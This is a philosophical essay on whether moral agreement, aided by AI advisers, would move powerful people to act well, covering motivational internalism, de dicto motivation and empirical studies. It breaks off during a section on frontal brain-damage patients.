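# Whether moral agreement would lead people to act well with the power AI gives them

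## The steps between agreeing on what is right and doing it

Moral convergence happens when people who start from different moral views come to hold the same one. Philosophers have long disagreed about how far it could go. Advanced AI has made the question practical, because AI advisers may come to reason about ethics better than any human can and could help people with opposed views find their mistakes. But people who agree about what is right may still fail to do it. Many already agree that they ought to give more to charity, for example, and do not. This raises the questions of how far moral agreement would make the future go well, and what else would have to happen.

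Besides giving advice, AI could make people's decisions more consequential. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill expect the people who decide how society goes to be millions or even billions of times richer than people are today. Some of their decisions may also be hard to undo. MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), the series that contains the essay, gives the example of settling other star systems. The earliest settlers might claim nearly all the resources anyone will ever be able to reach, so people who failed to act on their beliefs at that point might not get another chance.

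Between reflection and a good result lie several steps, and any of them can fail:

1. People are willing to reflect on what is right, and to let the answer surprise them.
2. They form the correct belief.
3. The belief gives them some motive to act.
4. That motive outweighs their other motives.
5. They carry out what they intend.
6. The acts of many people add up to a good result.

The psychologist James Rest's Four Component Model of 1983, which *Assessing Ethical Skills* (2021) adapts for teachers and assessors, divides a moral act into sensitivity (noticing how one's actions affect others), judgement, motivation and the character to follow through. His model describes one person's response to one situation. The list above covers more, because it begins with whether people want to ask what is right at all and ends with what happens when a great many of them act at once.

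The risk of failure accumulates across the steps. If each of the six steps had a 90% chance of succeeding, given that the earlier ones had, the whole chain would succeed about 53% of the time. At 80% per step, it would succeed about 26% of the time. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Later steps can also affect earlier ones. For example, a person who foresees that a belief would require sacrifices may avoid forming it.

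### Why "motivational" is a separate condition

Moorhouse and MacAskill use the term WAM-convergence for moral convergence that is widespread, accurate and motivational, meaning that most people with power come to understand correctly what makes the future good and want, to a significant degree, to bring it about. They assume that if this happened, and no earlier event had put the best futures out of reach, things would go very well. On that assumption, even rule by a world dictator might turn out well, provided the dictator worked out what is valuable and then pursued it. A dictator could learn what is valuable and not want it, though a surprising number of people who commented on drafts of the essay thought, roughly, that a dictator would do both.

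The case for taking that possibility seriously starts from moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks or wants. If realism is correct, there is no particular reason to expect the moral truth to match what people already like, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think it would probably strike most people as weird, even alien. Good arguments might still convince people of it. Philosophers dispute whether moral beliefs motivate people by their very nature. If they do, people have a reason to avoid acquiring the belief, much as they avoid a lecture about how much they owe to charity. If they don't, a whole society could hold the right view and carry on as before. Moral agreement could fail to change conduct in either case, so the condition needs its own name.

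Someone who rejects moral realism faces a smaller gap between what is right and what she wants. On one such view, a person should aim at whatever she would want after idealised reflection, an imagined process in which she thinks with full information, ample time and no reasoning errors. Those wishes are less likely to repel her than an alien moral truth. The difficulty is then getting people to agree. Two people might both become classical utilitarians, who hold that only happiness has value in itself, and still disagree about which experiences are best and what sorts of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. Moorhouse and MacAskill see little reason to expect people who reflect separately to answer all such questions the same way. If they are right, people are most likely to agree about morality if realism is true, but that is also when their motivation to act morally is least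 secure.

In *Moral realism*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one contributor is more optimistic about agreement without realism. They give a probability of about 75% that a fair share of possible minds would reach roughly the same values after reflection, whether or not realism is true. The evidence is mostly intuitive: people seem to make moral progress by reflecting, in ways that their former selves would accept. Another participant replies that conformity within a society could explain the overlap. Even on the optimistic view, acting on the right answer is a further requirement. The first contributor imagines giving someone control of the universe, and would mainly want to know whether that person would make a serious effort at working out the right thing "and then doing it".

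### Wanting the good and wanting good things

A man drives his elderly neighbour to hospital every Thursday because he is fond of her. He would keep driving her even if somebody convinced him that spending the same hours at a food bank would do more good. Philosophers call his motive *de re* because he wants a particular thing that is in fact good, and wants it for itself. Another volunteer drives a patient to the same hospital because she has concluded that this is the best use of her Thursdays, and the argument about the food bank would change what she does. Her motive is *de dicto*, meaning that she wants to do what is good, whatever that turns out to be. The two drivers behave differently only when their beliefs about what is best change.

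The motivation in WAM-convergence is *de dicto*. Reflection reliably changes how people act only if their aims follow their beliefs about what is good. The fond driver can sincerely join a new moral consensus and still spend his Thursdays exactly as before. Wanting the good *de dicto* also gives a person a reason to find out what it is. Most people probably have some of each motive, but Moorhouse and MacAskill think the *de dicto* kind is weak at present. They describe people as having "a bunch of things they like, including their own power", and as wanting more of those things.

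This does not make *de re* motives morally second-rate. People act on them when they feed their children and take neighbours to hospital, and they don't need to agree on moral theory to do so. But these motives extend only to what people already care about. How much that limit matters depends on how hard it is to achieve a very good future.

### How narrow the target may be

In the *Better Futures* series, Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future mostly great if it is at least half as good as a best feasible future, one that humanity would reach if things went exceptionally well. A future is half as good as the best feasible one if getting it for certain would be exactly as good as a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction. They call mostly-great futures a narrow target on a given moral view if such futures have less than about a 1% chance, assuming that humanity survives and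 that people try no harder than they do today to bring about the best outcomes *de dicto*, that is, whatever those outcomes turn out to be.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. They consider a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion happy people live in peace and freedom, with the Earth restored and very little animal suffering. They think even that world could lose most of its achievable value through one moral mistake that its inhabitants never notice, perhaps about how to treat digital minds or how many people there should be.

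A toy model illustrates the reasoning by treating the value of the future as the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Six factors of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is only 0.021 because one of them is so low. With five random factors, the expected product is 1/2 to the fifth power, or about 0.03, while an outcome at the 99.9th percentile scores 0.48. A typical future in this model is therefore far worse than the best ones, even though its factors average 0.5.

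This result depends heavily on the assumption that the factors are independent. If wiser institutions raised every factor together, good futures would be far more common. In the extreme case where the five factors always took the same value, the expected product would be one sixth, more than five times as high as when they are independent. The model shows how value could be fragile but doesn't establish that it is.

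If the target is narrow, people are very unlikely to reach it without aiming at it unless some mechanism leads them there. Such mechanisms exist: natural selection produced wings without anyone intending it, and Adam Smith's butcher and baker supply dinner out of self-interest. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that self-interest would work well enough in this case. It gives people little reason to create good lives that don't benefit them, and it may give them reason to create digital servants whose quality of life is poor. It is also not enough for people to find good things useful for other purposes. Someone who values books because reading is useful will own fewer of them than someone who simply wants as many books as possible.

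The narrow-target premise is disputed, and its proponents admit that it is not intuitive. It implies that many futures that seem wonderful, even if guaranteed, would be worse than a 60–40 gamble between a near-best future and extinction, and a reader could fairly reject it for that reason. On some moral views, a modest share of the available resources would secure most of the value there could be, though Moorhouse and MacAskill find such views hard to defend. Katja Grace, in *But exactly how complex and fragile*, questions the older claim that getting human values even slightly wrong would make most futures worthless. The usual illustrations, such as a world that replays one perfect experience for ever, involve rather special kinds of slight error. MacAskill's more recent work supports the premise. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026) argues that near-copies of a good life add less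 and less value, so a future full of joyful but similar lives could still miss most of what was possible.

A reader in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* granted that a mostly-great future is a narrow target, and asked why anyone should steer for it when they could improve society's present course and settle for a very good future. Moorhouse hoped the two approaches would recommend similar actions in practice. He also stressed that a future worth a tiny fraction of the best one might still be wildly better than the present, and its joy and freedom would be entirely real. The future could therefore "go well" by being much better than today or by being mostly great. Ordinary kindness, helped by wealth and good institutions, might be enough for the first. The second, if the target is that narrow, would need people who want the good *de dicto*, meaning whatever the good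 turns out to be.

### The owner of a fortune

In a hypothetical case, Ruth owns a company whose AI systems have earned her $100 billion. The company's several million digital workers are complex enough that they may have interests. Over a year of conversations with an AI adviser, Ruth comes to accept that most of her money should go to strangers and that the workers deserve protection, including from being deleted whenever a job ends. In this example, she is right about both.

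Ruth might never have started to reflect. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill's short summary of the longer essay, warns that people may avoid reflection that threatens their identity, ideology or self-interest. Politicians choose advisers who broadly share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice. Ruth could have used her adviser in the same way without feeling evasive. People can also have decent reasons for not wanting to reflect. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine someone who is buying a birthday present for a partner, and who suspects that countless years of ethical thought would leave no justification for favouring the partner over anyone else. That person might not want to let their wiser self choose how to spend the money. Even when better advice is available, people may not be in the habit of asking for it. They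 seldom defer to moral philosophers before high-stakes decisions now, as *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better* points out, and they may treat a wise AI the same way.

Or Ruth might have asked her AI adviser and not believed the answer. An argument that would persuade her after a million years of thought might not persuade her in an afternoon. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare explaining such an argument to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest. The adviser's answer could also be wrong. MacAskill worries that biased training of AI advisers could lead people to the convenient view that digital beings are mere tools. Ruth is badly placed to notice this bias, because she pays for the adviser and profits from the workers.

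She may now sincerely believe that her workers deserve protection and still feel no motivation to protect them. Or she may be motivated only because she has grown fond of the few dozen digital workers she talks to. That motive is *de re*, and it would protect only those few dozen. If she learned that another system, one she found repellent, had a stronger claim on her help, her fondness would give her no reason to help that system instead.

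A person can also have a genuine moral motive but a stronger competing one. Ruth would like strangers to have the money, but she would rather keep control of the company and leave it to her children. Even if her moral motive is the stronger one, she still has to act. She resolves to sign the money over in the spring, but when spring comes she postpones it until the autumn. She still thinks that giving would be best, so she is acting against her own judgement, which philosophers call weakness of will.

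Suppose, finally, that Ruth gives away $90 billion and stops deleting workers. Protected workers cost more to run, so a rival who deletes his at the end of every job undercuts her, and within a few years he owns most of the industry's digital workers. He may well agree with her about ethics. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that a society could fail to achieve what its moral view recommends even if that view motivated nearly everyone, because evolutionary forces, rather than deliberate choice, might determine its course. Ruth could pay her rival to treat his workers better, and such bargains might recover part of the loss. But if legislators have already given owners permanent, unlimited rights over digital workers that no later legislature can amend, even universal agreement about what those workers deserve will come too late to help them.

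## Whether a moral belief moves the person who holds it

Ruth, the owner of the AI company, now believes that her digital workers deserve protection. Does that belief give her any motive to protect them? Factual beliefs don't seem to motivate people on their own. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006), someone who believes an antibiotic will cure her infection has a motive to take it only if she also wants to get better or thinks she ought to. Moral beliefs seem different, because people who decide that an act is right usually feel some motivation to do it, and that motivation usually changes when they change their minds.

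In *Motivational Internalism and the Challenge of Amoralism*, Bromwich imagines a man who can't decide whether to vote. Just before the polls close, a friend convinces him that he morally ought to. He replies that, with that problem off his mind, he is going home to bed. He knows that he ought to vote but doesn't see why that gives him any motive to. Most people would find this baffling, and some would doubt that he really thinks he ought to vote.

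Motivational internalists share that doubt. They hold that a sincere moral judgement necessarily brings some motive to act on it, at least in a rational or normal person. Motivational externalists hold that a judgement motivates only with the help of some further desire, such as sympathy or a wish to be a good person. Most people have such desires, so externalists can agree that moral judgements usually motivate people while denying that they necessarily do. If externalists are right, Ruth could understand exactly what she owes her workers and have no motive to provide it.

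### Cases that have weakened internalism

The strongest internalists hold that anyone who judges that she ought to do something has a motive to do it that outweighs all her other motives. Suikkanen (2023), in *Normative Judgments, Motivation, and Evolution*, notes that philosophers rarely defend this view. Weak internalists hold only that she has some motive, which other motives may outweigh. (Some authors use "strong internalism" for a different claim, that a moral judgement motivates without the help of any desire.)

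Even weak internalism rules out the amoralist, a person who sincerely judges that an act is right and has no motive at all to do it. Bromwich mentions a bully who readily accepts that he shouldn't taunt a classmate and does it anyway. He isn't a good counterexample, because he may feel some reluctance that his other motives outweigh. The philosopher Richard Joyce uses a case that is harder for internalism to explain, a character of the Marquis de Sade's called Eugenie. She is well brought up and morally sensitive, but a pair of libertines corrupt her. Afterwards she still seems to use moral words as she did before, calling charity good and licentiousness wicked, but what she calls good now repels her and what she calls wicked attracts her.

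Internalists usually reply that such people don't really make moral judgements. R. M. Hare thought that they use moral words in an "inverted commas" sense, to report what other people call right or wrong. An unrepentant criminal does this when he tells the judge that he knows what he did was wrong, hoping for a shorter sentence. Michael Smith thinks that amoralists try to make moral judgements and fail. Critics find these replies ad hoc, because the main reason to deny that Eugenie makes moral judgements is that internalism would otherwise be false.

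Bromwich tries to give an independent reason, arguing that someone could accurately sort right acts from wrong ones without understanding rightness. In a thought experiment of Tyler Burge's, a man can pick out sofas perfectly well but doesn't understand what a sofa is. He believes that sofas are works of art or religious objects, and that most of them would collapse if anyone sat down. The example blocks the externalist inference that amoralists understand moral words because they sort acts as accurately as anyone else. But it doesn't establish that Eugenie has misunderstood anything, because she need not have a false theory about charity, as the man does about sofas.

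Intuitions about these cases differ. *Recent Work on Motivational Internalism* (Björklund, Björnsson and colleagues, 2011) describes a study in which Shaun Nichols asked people without philosophical training about psychopaths. Most said that psychopaths can understand moral requirements while lacking the matching motives, which counts against internalism as an account of the ordinary concept of moral judgement. Philosophers also disagree about whether certain patients with frontal brain damage are real amoralists. One suggestion is that the two sides have different concepts of moral judgement. If so, much of the dispute matters little for how the future goes. A world run by people like Eugenie, who can say which acts are right but have no wish to do them, would go equally badly whether or not their opinions count as moral judgements.

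Depression creates a different problem for internalists, because they can't easily claim that depressed people don't mean what they say. Alfred Mele describes a woman whose husband and children have died in a plane crash. For years she has helped an ailing uncle, believing she was required to. She still believes it, but she is now clinically depressed and has no motive to help him. Most internalists accept such cases and add a condition. According to one version of this conditional internalism, a person who judges that she ought to do something has some motive to do it if she is psychologically normal. Other versions require instead that she be practically rational or, in one associated with John McDowell, that she properly perceive what morality requires in the situation.

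These conditions need independent content, or the theory becomes trivial. Adina Roskies makes this objection to the appeal to rationality. If being practically rational just means wanting to do what one judges best, then it is true by definition that rational people want to do what they judge best, and we learn nothing about moral judgement from it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case that is difficult even for conditional internalists. A woman judges that she morally ought to work to help the sick and poor, and she does so for 20 years. She then concludes that she has done enough and loses her motivation. She isn't depressed or apathetic, and she still judges that she ought to do the work. An internalist might suspect that she has changed her mind, since "I have done enough" can mean "I am no longer obliged to do more". But it can also mean that she is no longer willing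 to do more, and many people leave demanding work while still thinking that they ought to have stayed.

Deferred internalism allows for the aid worker. On this view, a person who judges that she ought to do something either has some motive to do it or has a judgement that is suitably connected to others that do come with motives. The aid worker's judgement is connected in this way to her earlier ones, which moved her. On some versions, a person can make moral judgements without any motive as long as such judgements move the people around her. Björklund and colleagues explain the appeal of these views with two cases. If someone who once lived by the belief that a life of service is good stops caring about other people, it seems natural to say that she has kept the belief and lost the motive. If someone has never cared about anybody but herself, it is less clear that she believes it at all.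 It would be stranger still if a whole community used the words "right" and "wrong" much as others do, but nobody in it had ever been moved by judging something right or wrong. Externalists reply that they can imagine an amoralist without any such background of motivation.

Each of these changes makes internalism easier to defend, but also means that it guarantees less. Deferred internalists can accept that Ruth holds the correct view, is perfectly well, and will never do anything to help her workers.

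### Whether belief can motivate without desire

Internalists and externalists disagree about whether moral judgements always motivate. Philosophers also disagree about whether any belief can motivate without a desire. According to the Humean theory of motivation, no belief can. Ruth may believe that deletion harms her workers, but on this view she will do nothing about it unless she also has a relevant desire, such as a desire to avoid causing harm. The Humean theory is probably still the majority view among philosophers.

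One argument for the Humean theory starts from the fact that people with the same belief often act differently. Two people may both believe they have a duty to contribute to famine relief, but only one of them sends Oxfam a cheque. The obvious explanation is that they want different things. Opponents reply that the two may differ in their other beliefs, or that a competing motive may have outweighed the one the belief produced.

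A deeper argument appeals to the "direction of fit" of beliefs and desires. If a man believes that there is milk in the fridge and finds none, his belief is false and he should drop it. If he wants there to be milk in the fridge and finds none, he has no reason to drop the desire, but he does have a reason to buy milk. A belief is supposed to match the world, while a desire moves a person to change the world to match it. A single mental state that was both a belief and a desire with the same content would therefore have to be dropped and also kept when the person found that the facts were otherwise. Humeans conclude that beliefs and desires are always separate states, so a person could in principle have any belief without any particular desire.

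Margaret Little replies that one state could have both directions of fit if they applied to different contents. A virtuous person might believe that suffering *ought* to be relieved and desire that it *be* relieved. Discovering that people are still suffering counts against neither. Other critics appeal to experience. Someone asked why she resisted a strong temptation will probably mention what she believed was right, not what she wanted. Humeans answer that people are poor judges of their own motives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, neither side's arguments are fully convincing, and the answer may depend on larger theories of agency and responsibility.

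If internalism and the Humean theory are both true, something surprising seems to follow. Russ Shafer-Landau sets out the argument in three lines:

1. Necessarily, anyone who sincerely judges an action right has some motive to act accordingly.
2. Beliefs by themselves neither motivate nor produce any state that does.
3. Therefore, moral judgements are not beliefs.

Non-cognitivists, such as A. J. Ayer, Hare and Simon Blackburn, accept the conclusion. They think that judging an act right means having an attitude towards it that is more like a desire than a belief. Anyone who thinks that moral judgements are beliefs must find a fault in the argument. Peter Railton, Richard Boyd and David Brink, who are externalists, reject the first line. McDowell rejects the second, because he thinks that some moral beliefs can motivate without a separate desire. Shafer-Landau rejects both, because he thinks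 that moral beliefs can motivate by themselves but don't always do so. Jon Tresan accepts a form of internalism but denies that the conclusion follows. He points out that a planet by definition orbits a star, though nothing in what the planet is made of forces it to. In the same way, a belief might count as *moral* only if motivation accompanies it, even though the belief itself has no more power to motivate than any other.

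Smith also wants to keep both premises, in refined form, and still treat moral judgements as beliefs. In his 1994 book *The Moral Problem*, he argues that to judge an act right is to believe that everyone's fully rational self would want people to do it in those circumstances. He thinks it would be incoherent to believe this and have no desire to do the act, so a rational person will acquire the desire. Suikkanen (2024), in *How to Dissolve the Moral Problem*, objects that Smith never explains this incoherence. Two beliefs conflict if they can't both be true, and two desires conflict if nobody could satisfy both. But the belief that Ruth's rational self would want her to free her workers can be true whether or not she frees them, so it doesn't conflict in either way with a desire to keep them. Suikkanen says that after 30 years of debate, philosophers still don't agree on which of the incompatible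 claims to give up.

Smith's 1994 solution also required moral convergence. If rightness depends on what everyone's fully rational self would want, then all fully rational selves must want the same things, or there are no moral facts. The theory would have supported the hope that reflection will lead people both to agree and to act, but Smith no longer thinks it works. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) concedes that his argument for convergence failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers who each make their views as coherent as possible and carefully consider the other's premises. One ends up a utilitarian and the other a contractualist, who thinks that right acts are those that fit principles nobody could reasonably reject. To say which of them reasoned from bad premises, Smith would already need to know what ideal reasoners would want, which is what he was trying to establish.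 He has since offered a different argument, based on the nature of agency, that ideal agents would want everyone to be able to pursue their own aims and would not want to interfere.

### Smith's charge that wanting to do right is a fetish

*The Moral Problem* also contains an influential argument against externalism, and it concerns the *de dicto* motive that WAM-convergence requires. Smith imagines a man who has always thought that he should vote libertarian. In an argument with a friend he comes to believe that he ought to vote for the social democrats. If he is a good and strong-willed person, he will now want to vote for them. Smith then reasons as follows:

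1. In good and strong-willed people, motivation reliably tracks changes in moral judgement.
2. Internalists can explain this easily, because on their view the new judgement brings a new motive with it.
3. Externalists need a further desire that will turn whatever the person newly judges to be right into something that he wants to do.
4. Only a *de dicto* desire to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be, could do this reliably. The voter must therefore want to vote for the social democrats only as a way of doing what is right.
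5. But good people care directly about honesty, justice, and the welfare of their children and friends. To care about nothing except doing what one believes to be right is "a fetish or moral vice".
6. Externalists therefore give a false picture of good people, and internalism is the better theory.

Smith supports the fifth step with an example from Bernard Williams. A man saves his wife from danger, moved by the thought that saving her is the right thing to do. Williams said such a man has "one thought too many". His wife might reasonably hope that he was thinking only of her.

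In *Belief, reason, and motivation*, Copp (1997) judges Smith's defence of internalism unsuccessful, and he and others have attacked the argument at almost every step. Many point out that the two kinds of motive can coexist. A man can love his wife and also want to do what is right. Sigrún Svavarsdóttir argues that a good person's desire to be moral helps her come to want to do what she judges she should. The new desire may then stop depending on her desire to be moral. For example, a woman might start visiting a lonely neighbour because she thinks she should, and a year later go because she enjoys his company and worries about him. Carbonell similarly sees no fetish in a *de dicto* desire that works together with *de re* ones.

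It is also unclear what makes a desire objectionably derivative. Tenenbaum, in *Externalism, motivation, and moral knowledge*, considers a mother called Mary, who becomes convinced that she ought to give her children fun as well as develop their talents. If a desire is derivative whenever it rests on some other mental state, then her new desire is derivative on almost anyone's theory, probably including Smith's, because it rests on her belief about what she should do. If only desires for a means to some further end are derivative, externalists avoid the objection, because helping the poor is itself acting rightly, not a means to it. A desire also isn't objectionably derivative merely because another desire caused it. A man who met his wife because he was attracted to chess players can still love her for herself.

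Other critics defend the *de dicto* motive directly. Bosco (2025), in *Is De Dicto motivation manifestly a no-go?*, describes a woman who wants to eat whatever is healthy and relies on doctors and dietitians to tell her what that is. Nobody would think this vicious. It is more sensible than a direct passion for leafy vegetables, which contain a lot of vitamin K and can be bad for people who take the blood thinner warfarin. Bosco also changes Smith's example so that the voter would be better off financially under the libertarians. The voter chooses the social democrats only because he thinks doing right matters more than his money. His *de dicto* motive leads him to act rightly, and it would be odd to call it a vice. Jonas Olson makes a similar point about a self-absorbed friend whom you don't much want at your party. You might invite him only because it would be wrong to make him so sad by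 leaving him out, and that is better than not inviting him.

These examples make Smith's fifth step look too strong. The husband who needs a principle to save his wife lacks love, but also wanting to do right wouldn't prevent him from loving her. For moral convergence, it matters less whether the *de dicto* motive is admirable than whether people have it and how strong it is. Smith's argument can't establish either, because its first step concerns only good and strong-willed people, and he doesn't estimate how many people with power are like that.

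A more serious worry is that a *de dicto* motive is only as good as the beliefs that guide it. Nomy Arpaly, who develops Smith's charge, thinks that people deserve moral praise only when they respond to the features that make an act right, so someone who conscientiously follows bad principles deserves none. If Ruth wanted to do whatever was right and her AI adviser convinced her that digital workers were mere tools, she would delete them with a clear conscience. An owner who had simply grown fond of his workers might hesitate. Strengthening people's *de dicto* motivation therefore makes their false moral beliefs more dangerous as well as making their true ones more useful.

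### What else could make motives follow beliefs

Externalists also deny Smith's fourth step, that only a *de dicto* desire could make motivation track judgement. David Copp suggests that good people might just be disposed to start wanting, for its own sake, whatever they come to believe is right. James Dreier calls such a person morally suggestible. He prefers a different model, in which a good person wants to *want* to do what is right. This second-order desire leads her to acquire direct desires for particular things, which she then cares about for themselves. Smith would probably find the second-order desire just as self-absorbed, but Dreier doubts that anyone could reasonably object to it.

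In *Externalism and the Content of Moral Motivation*, Strandberg (2007) argues that ordinary *de re* desires explain most cases. Suppose a woman thinks that helping people in need makes an act right, and she wants to help people in need. She gives no money to the beggars in town because she expects them to spend it on drugs. When she learns that they won't, she judges that she ought to give and wants to give. She still has the same desire to help people in need, and has only learned that giving to the beggars would satisfy it.

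Cases are difficult when a person changes her view of what makes acts right. Suppose the woman at first thought that acts are right when they help people to support themselves, but later decides that they are right when they help people in need. Her old desire won't explain why she now wants to give to the beggars. Strandberg suggests that she may already have wanted to help people in need, so her new moral view connects with that desire. He thinks this is typical. An egoist who becomes an altruist probably had some unselfish impulses to build on. But Strandberg accepts that people won't always already have a suitable desire, and when they don't, an externalist may need to appeal to a *de dicto* desire after all.

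Familiar moral progress may depend mostly on the easier cases. Someone who already dislikes cruelty needs only to learn that an animal is suffering to be moved by it. But if Moorhouse and MacAskill are right that the moral truth would strike most people as alien, accepting it would often be one of the harder cases. People might learn that most of what matters lies in experiences nobody has ever had, in minds unlike any that now exist, and few people have a desire that this discovery could build on.

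### How strong the motive has to be

In Plato's *Republic*, philosopher-kings can safely hold unchecked power because, on J. L. Mackie's reading, anyone who knows the Form of the Good will pursue it, whatever else she is inclined to do. Readers who expect a dictator to work out what is valuable and then pursue it hold a similar view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that philosophers now reject, apparently without exception, the idea that moral motivation ordinarily overrides other motives, and that they otherwise take no position on how strong it is. Smith, setting out the problem in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston 1989), described the motive that comes with a moral judgement as "not necessarily overriding".

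So internalism can be true even if people do very little good. If Ruth's new belief moves her to give strangers $100 and keep the rest of her $100 billion, weak internalists have no reason to doubt her sincerity. Greater certainty also doesn't have to bring greater motivation. Björklund and colleagues mention Nick Zangwill's argument that a person's motive can weaken while her moral belief stays just as firm.

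Suikkanen gives an evolutionary argument that the motive should often be fairly strong. Suikkanen assumes that humans evolved to make judgements about what they ought to do because this helped them plan and cooperate. In a hunting party, for instance, everyone might want the easy job of releasing the traps rather than chasing the animals. Agreeing on how to rotate the jobs helps the hunters only if it changes what they are motivated to do, and the new motivation must often be strong enough to outweigh their other desires. Suikkanen infers that natural selection probably gave judgements about what one ought to do a direct power to motivate people who are disposed to be coherent. A separate desire to do what one ought would be less reliable, because even basic desires, such as those for food and shelter, vary in strength.

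The argument supports modest optimism at most. Suikkanen presents it as defeasible, and it concerns all judgements about what one ought to do, not just moral ones. It also explains motives by the benefits of planning and cooperation. Hunters who take their turn at the chase get to eat, and their companions will notice if they skip it. Ruth's workers can do nothing comparable for her if she frees them, and other people might never find out if she doesn't. A mechanism that evolved to make people reliable partners might be too weak to make a very rich person give up most of what she owns.

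### Whether agreement could fail on either theory

According to Moorhouse and MacAskill's Forethought essay, people might agree on what is right but not be moved to do it if moral beliefs don't necessarily motivate those who hold them (externalism), or might avoid learning what is right if moral beliefs do necessarily motivate them (internalism). How far this dilemma holds depends on the form of internalism.

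| View | Could people agree and still not act? | Would they have reason to avoid the belief? |
|---|---|---|
| Strong internalism | No, except where something prevents them | Yes, if they expect it to be costly |
| Weak internalism | Yes, if other motives outweigh the moral one | Some, depending on how strong the motive would be |
| Conditional internalism | Yes, and with no motive at all if they don't meet the condition | Some, if they do meet it |
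| Deferred internalism | Yes, and with no motive at all if connected judgements have motivated them or others | Less, because the belief can exist without the motive |
| Externalism | Yes, if they lack the further desire or it is weak | Some, if they have the further desire |

The argument that people would avoid the truth works best if moral beliefs are strongly motivating. Moorhouse and MacAskill recognise this when they say that people will choose not to learn the correct view if moral beliefs are *highly* motivating by nature. Weak internalists don't claim that moral beliefs are so motivating. If a belief would bring only a slight motive, Ruth doesn't have much reason to avoid it, since she can accept it and keep her money with little discomfort. The dilemma remains, but as a matter of degree, because a stronger motive gives people more reason to avoid the belief, while a weaker one means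 the belief will make less difference if they acquire it.

People can also have reason to avoid moral knowledge if externalism is true. Suppose Ruth has a contingent desire to be a good person. She knows that if she concludes that her workers deserve protection, this desire will make her miserable until she acts. She therefore has the same reason not to ask whether they deserve it as she would if internalism were true, because she is evading the motive she expects to have, whatever its source.

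Ruth can avoid a conclusion, however, only if she suspects roughly what it is. People might learn an unexpected moral truth before they knew to avoid it, and children might grow up with a belief that their parents would have refused to consider. A person who already wants to do what is right has a reason to find out what it is, even if she will be worse off for it. The preference not to know is therefore strongest in people who expect that acting on the truth would require large sacrifices and who have little wish to be good.

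Advanced technology could make conditional internalism less reassuring than it is now. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that some people will enhance themselves or upload their minds and then modify themselves into very different forms. If moral judgements motivate only people who are psychologically normal, it is hard to say whether they would motivate people like these. In McDowell's version, motivation comes from seeing a situation as a virtuous person sees it. Someone who accepts a moral conclusion because a trusted AI system has endorsed it presumably hasn't seen the situation that way, much as a person can learn from a critic that a painting is beautiful and still find it dull. AI advice might then quickly give people the right moral beliefs without motivating them to act on those beliefs.

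The communal form of deferred internalism offers even less assurance. At most, it rules out a community in which moral judgements have never motivated anyone. It allows one in which they motivate ordinary people but not the few who control most of the resources. On Tresan's view, a society whose members lost all their moral motivation would no longer count as having moral beliefs, but describing them differently would not change how they behave.

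Non-cognitivists can explain why moral judgements motivate people, because they hold that judging an act right already involves having an attitude in favour of it. But this moves the difficulty to reaching agreement in the first place. If moral agreement means sharing attitudes, people can agree on the facts and still disagree morally. An adviser could correct all of Ruth's factual mistakes, and she might still disagree with her critics.

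Externalism allows moral motivation to be common and predictable without being necessary. Brink points out that it can be if sympathy is a deep and widespread part of human nature, as Hume believed. Railton concludes that anyone who wants people to take morality seriously should ask how to change the way people live so that acting morally more often serves the aims they already have. A law that made it cheaper to protect digital workers than to delete them would give even owners who care nothing for the workers a reason to protect them. Sympathy is less dependable when the beings who need help are unfamiliar or don't yet exist.

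If mostly-great futures are a narrow target, reaching one seems to require the *de dicto* motive that Smith calls a fetish when it is all that a person has. The conflict is limited, because the charge is most persuasive about spouses, children and friends, and direct concern for them usually leads people to act well anyway. Nobody yet loves the inhabitants of a distant galaxy whose existence depends on a decision about how to use its resources, so a person who makes that decision because she wants to do right isn't putting a principle in the place of affection.

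A person can act on a new moral belief without a *de dicto* desire, which is a desire to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be. Copp's morally suggestible person and the good person Smith describes would both do so, because each acquires a new, direct concern for whatever she comes to think is right. But they acquire that concern only after they have the belief. Without a *de dicto* desire, they have less reason to look for moral truths that nobody has yet put to them, or to question an answer that suits them.

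## What studies find about moral judgement and behaviour

Researchers can try to measure how much moral beliefs change what people do, whether or not those beliefs necessarily motivate them. They have studied patients with brain damage, ethics professors, students buying lunch, and volunteers given a coin to flip in private.

Someone who says that an act is right and then doesn't do it may not have meant what she said, her moral motive may have been weak, or a stronger motive may have won. If Ruth tells her AI adviser that her digital workers deserve protection and goes on deleting them, an observer sees the same behaviour in each case. But the remedies differ. If she didn't mean what she said, she still needs convincing, and if her moral motive is weak, she needs to care more. If a stronger motive won, she might act well as soon as doing so required her to give up less. Most studies record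 what people say and do but don't separately measure what they want, so they can show that people fail to act on their stated judgements but can't explain why.

### Patients with frontal brain damage

Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain near the midline, can change how people behave while leaving their intelligence largely intact. The famous case is Phineas Gage, a 19th-century railway foreman who survived an iron rod passing through his head. The neurologist Antonio Damasio and his collaborators studied more recent patients. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral psychology, empirical work in* (2012), such patients typically score well on Lawrence Kohlberg's tests, which measure how people reason about moral dilemmas. But their skin conductance, a sign of emotional arousal, changes little in response to morally charged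 material compared with other people's, and they report feeling less.

Adina Roskies argued in *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?* (2003) that these patients are counterexamples to any version of motivational internalism strong enough to be interesting, because they make much the same moral judgements as other people but aren't motivated by them.

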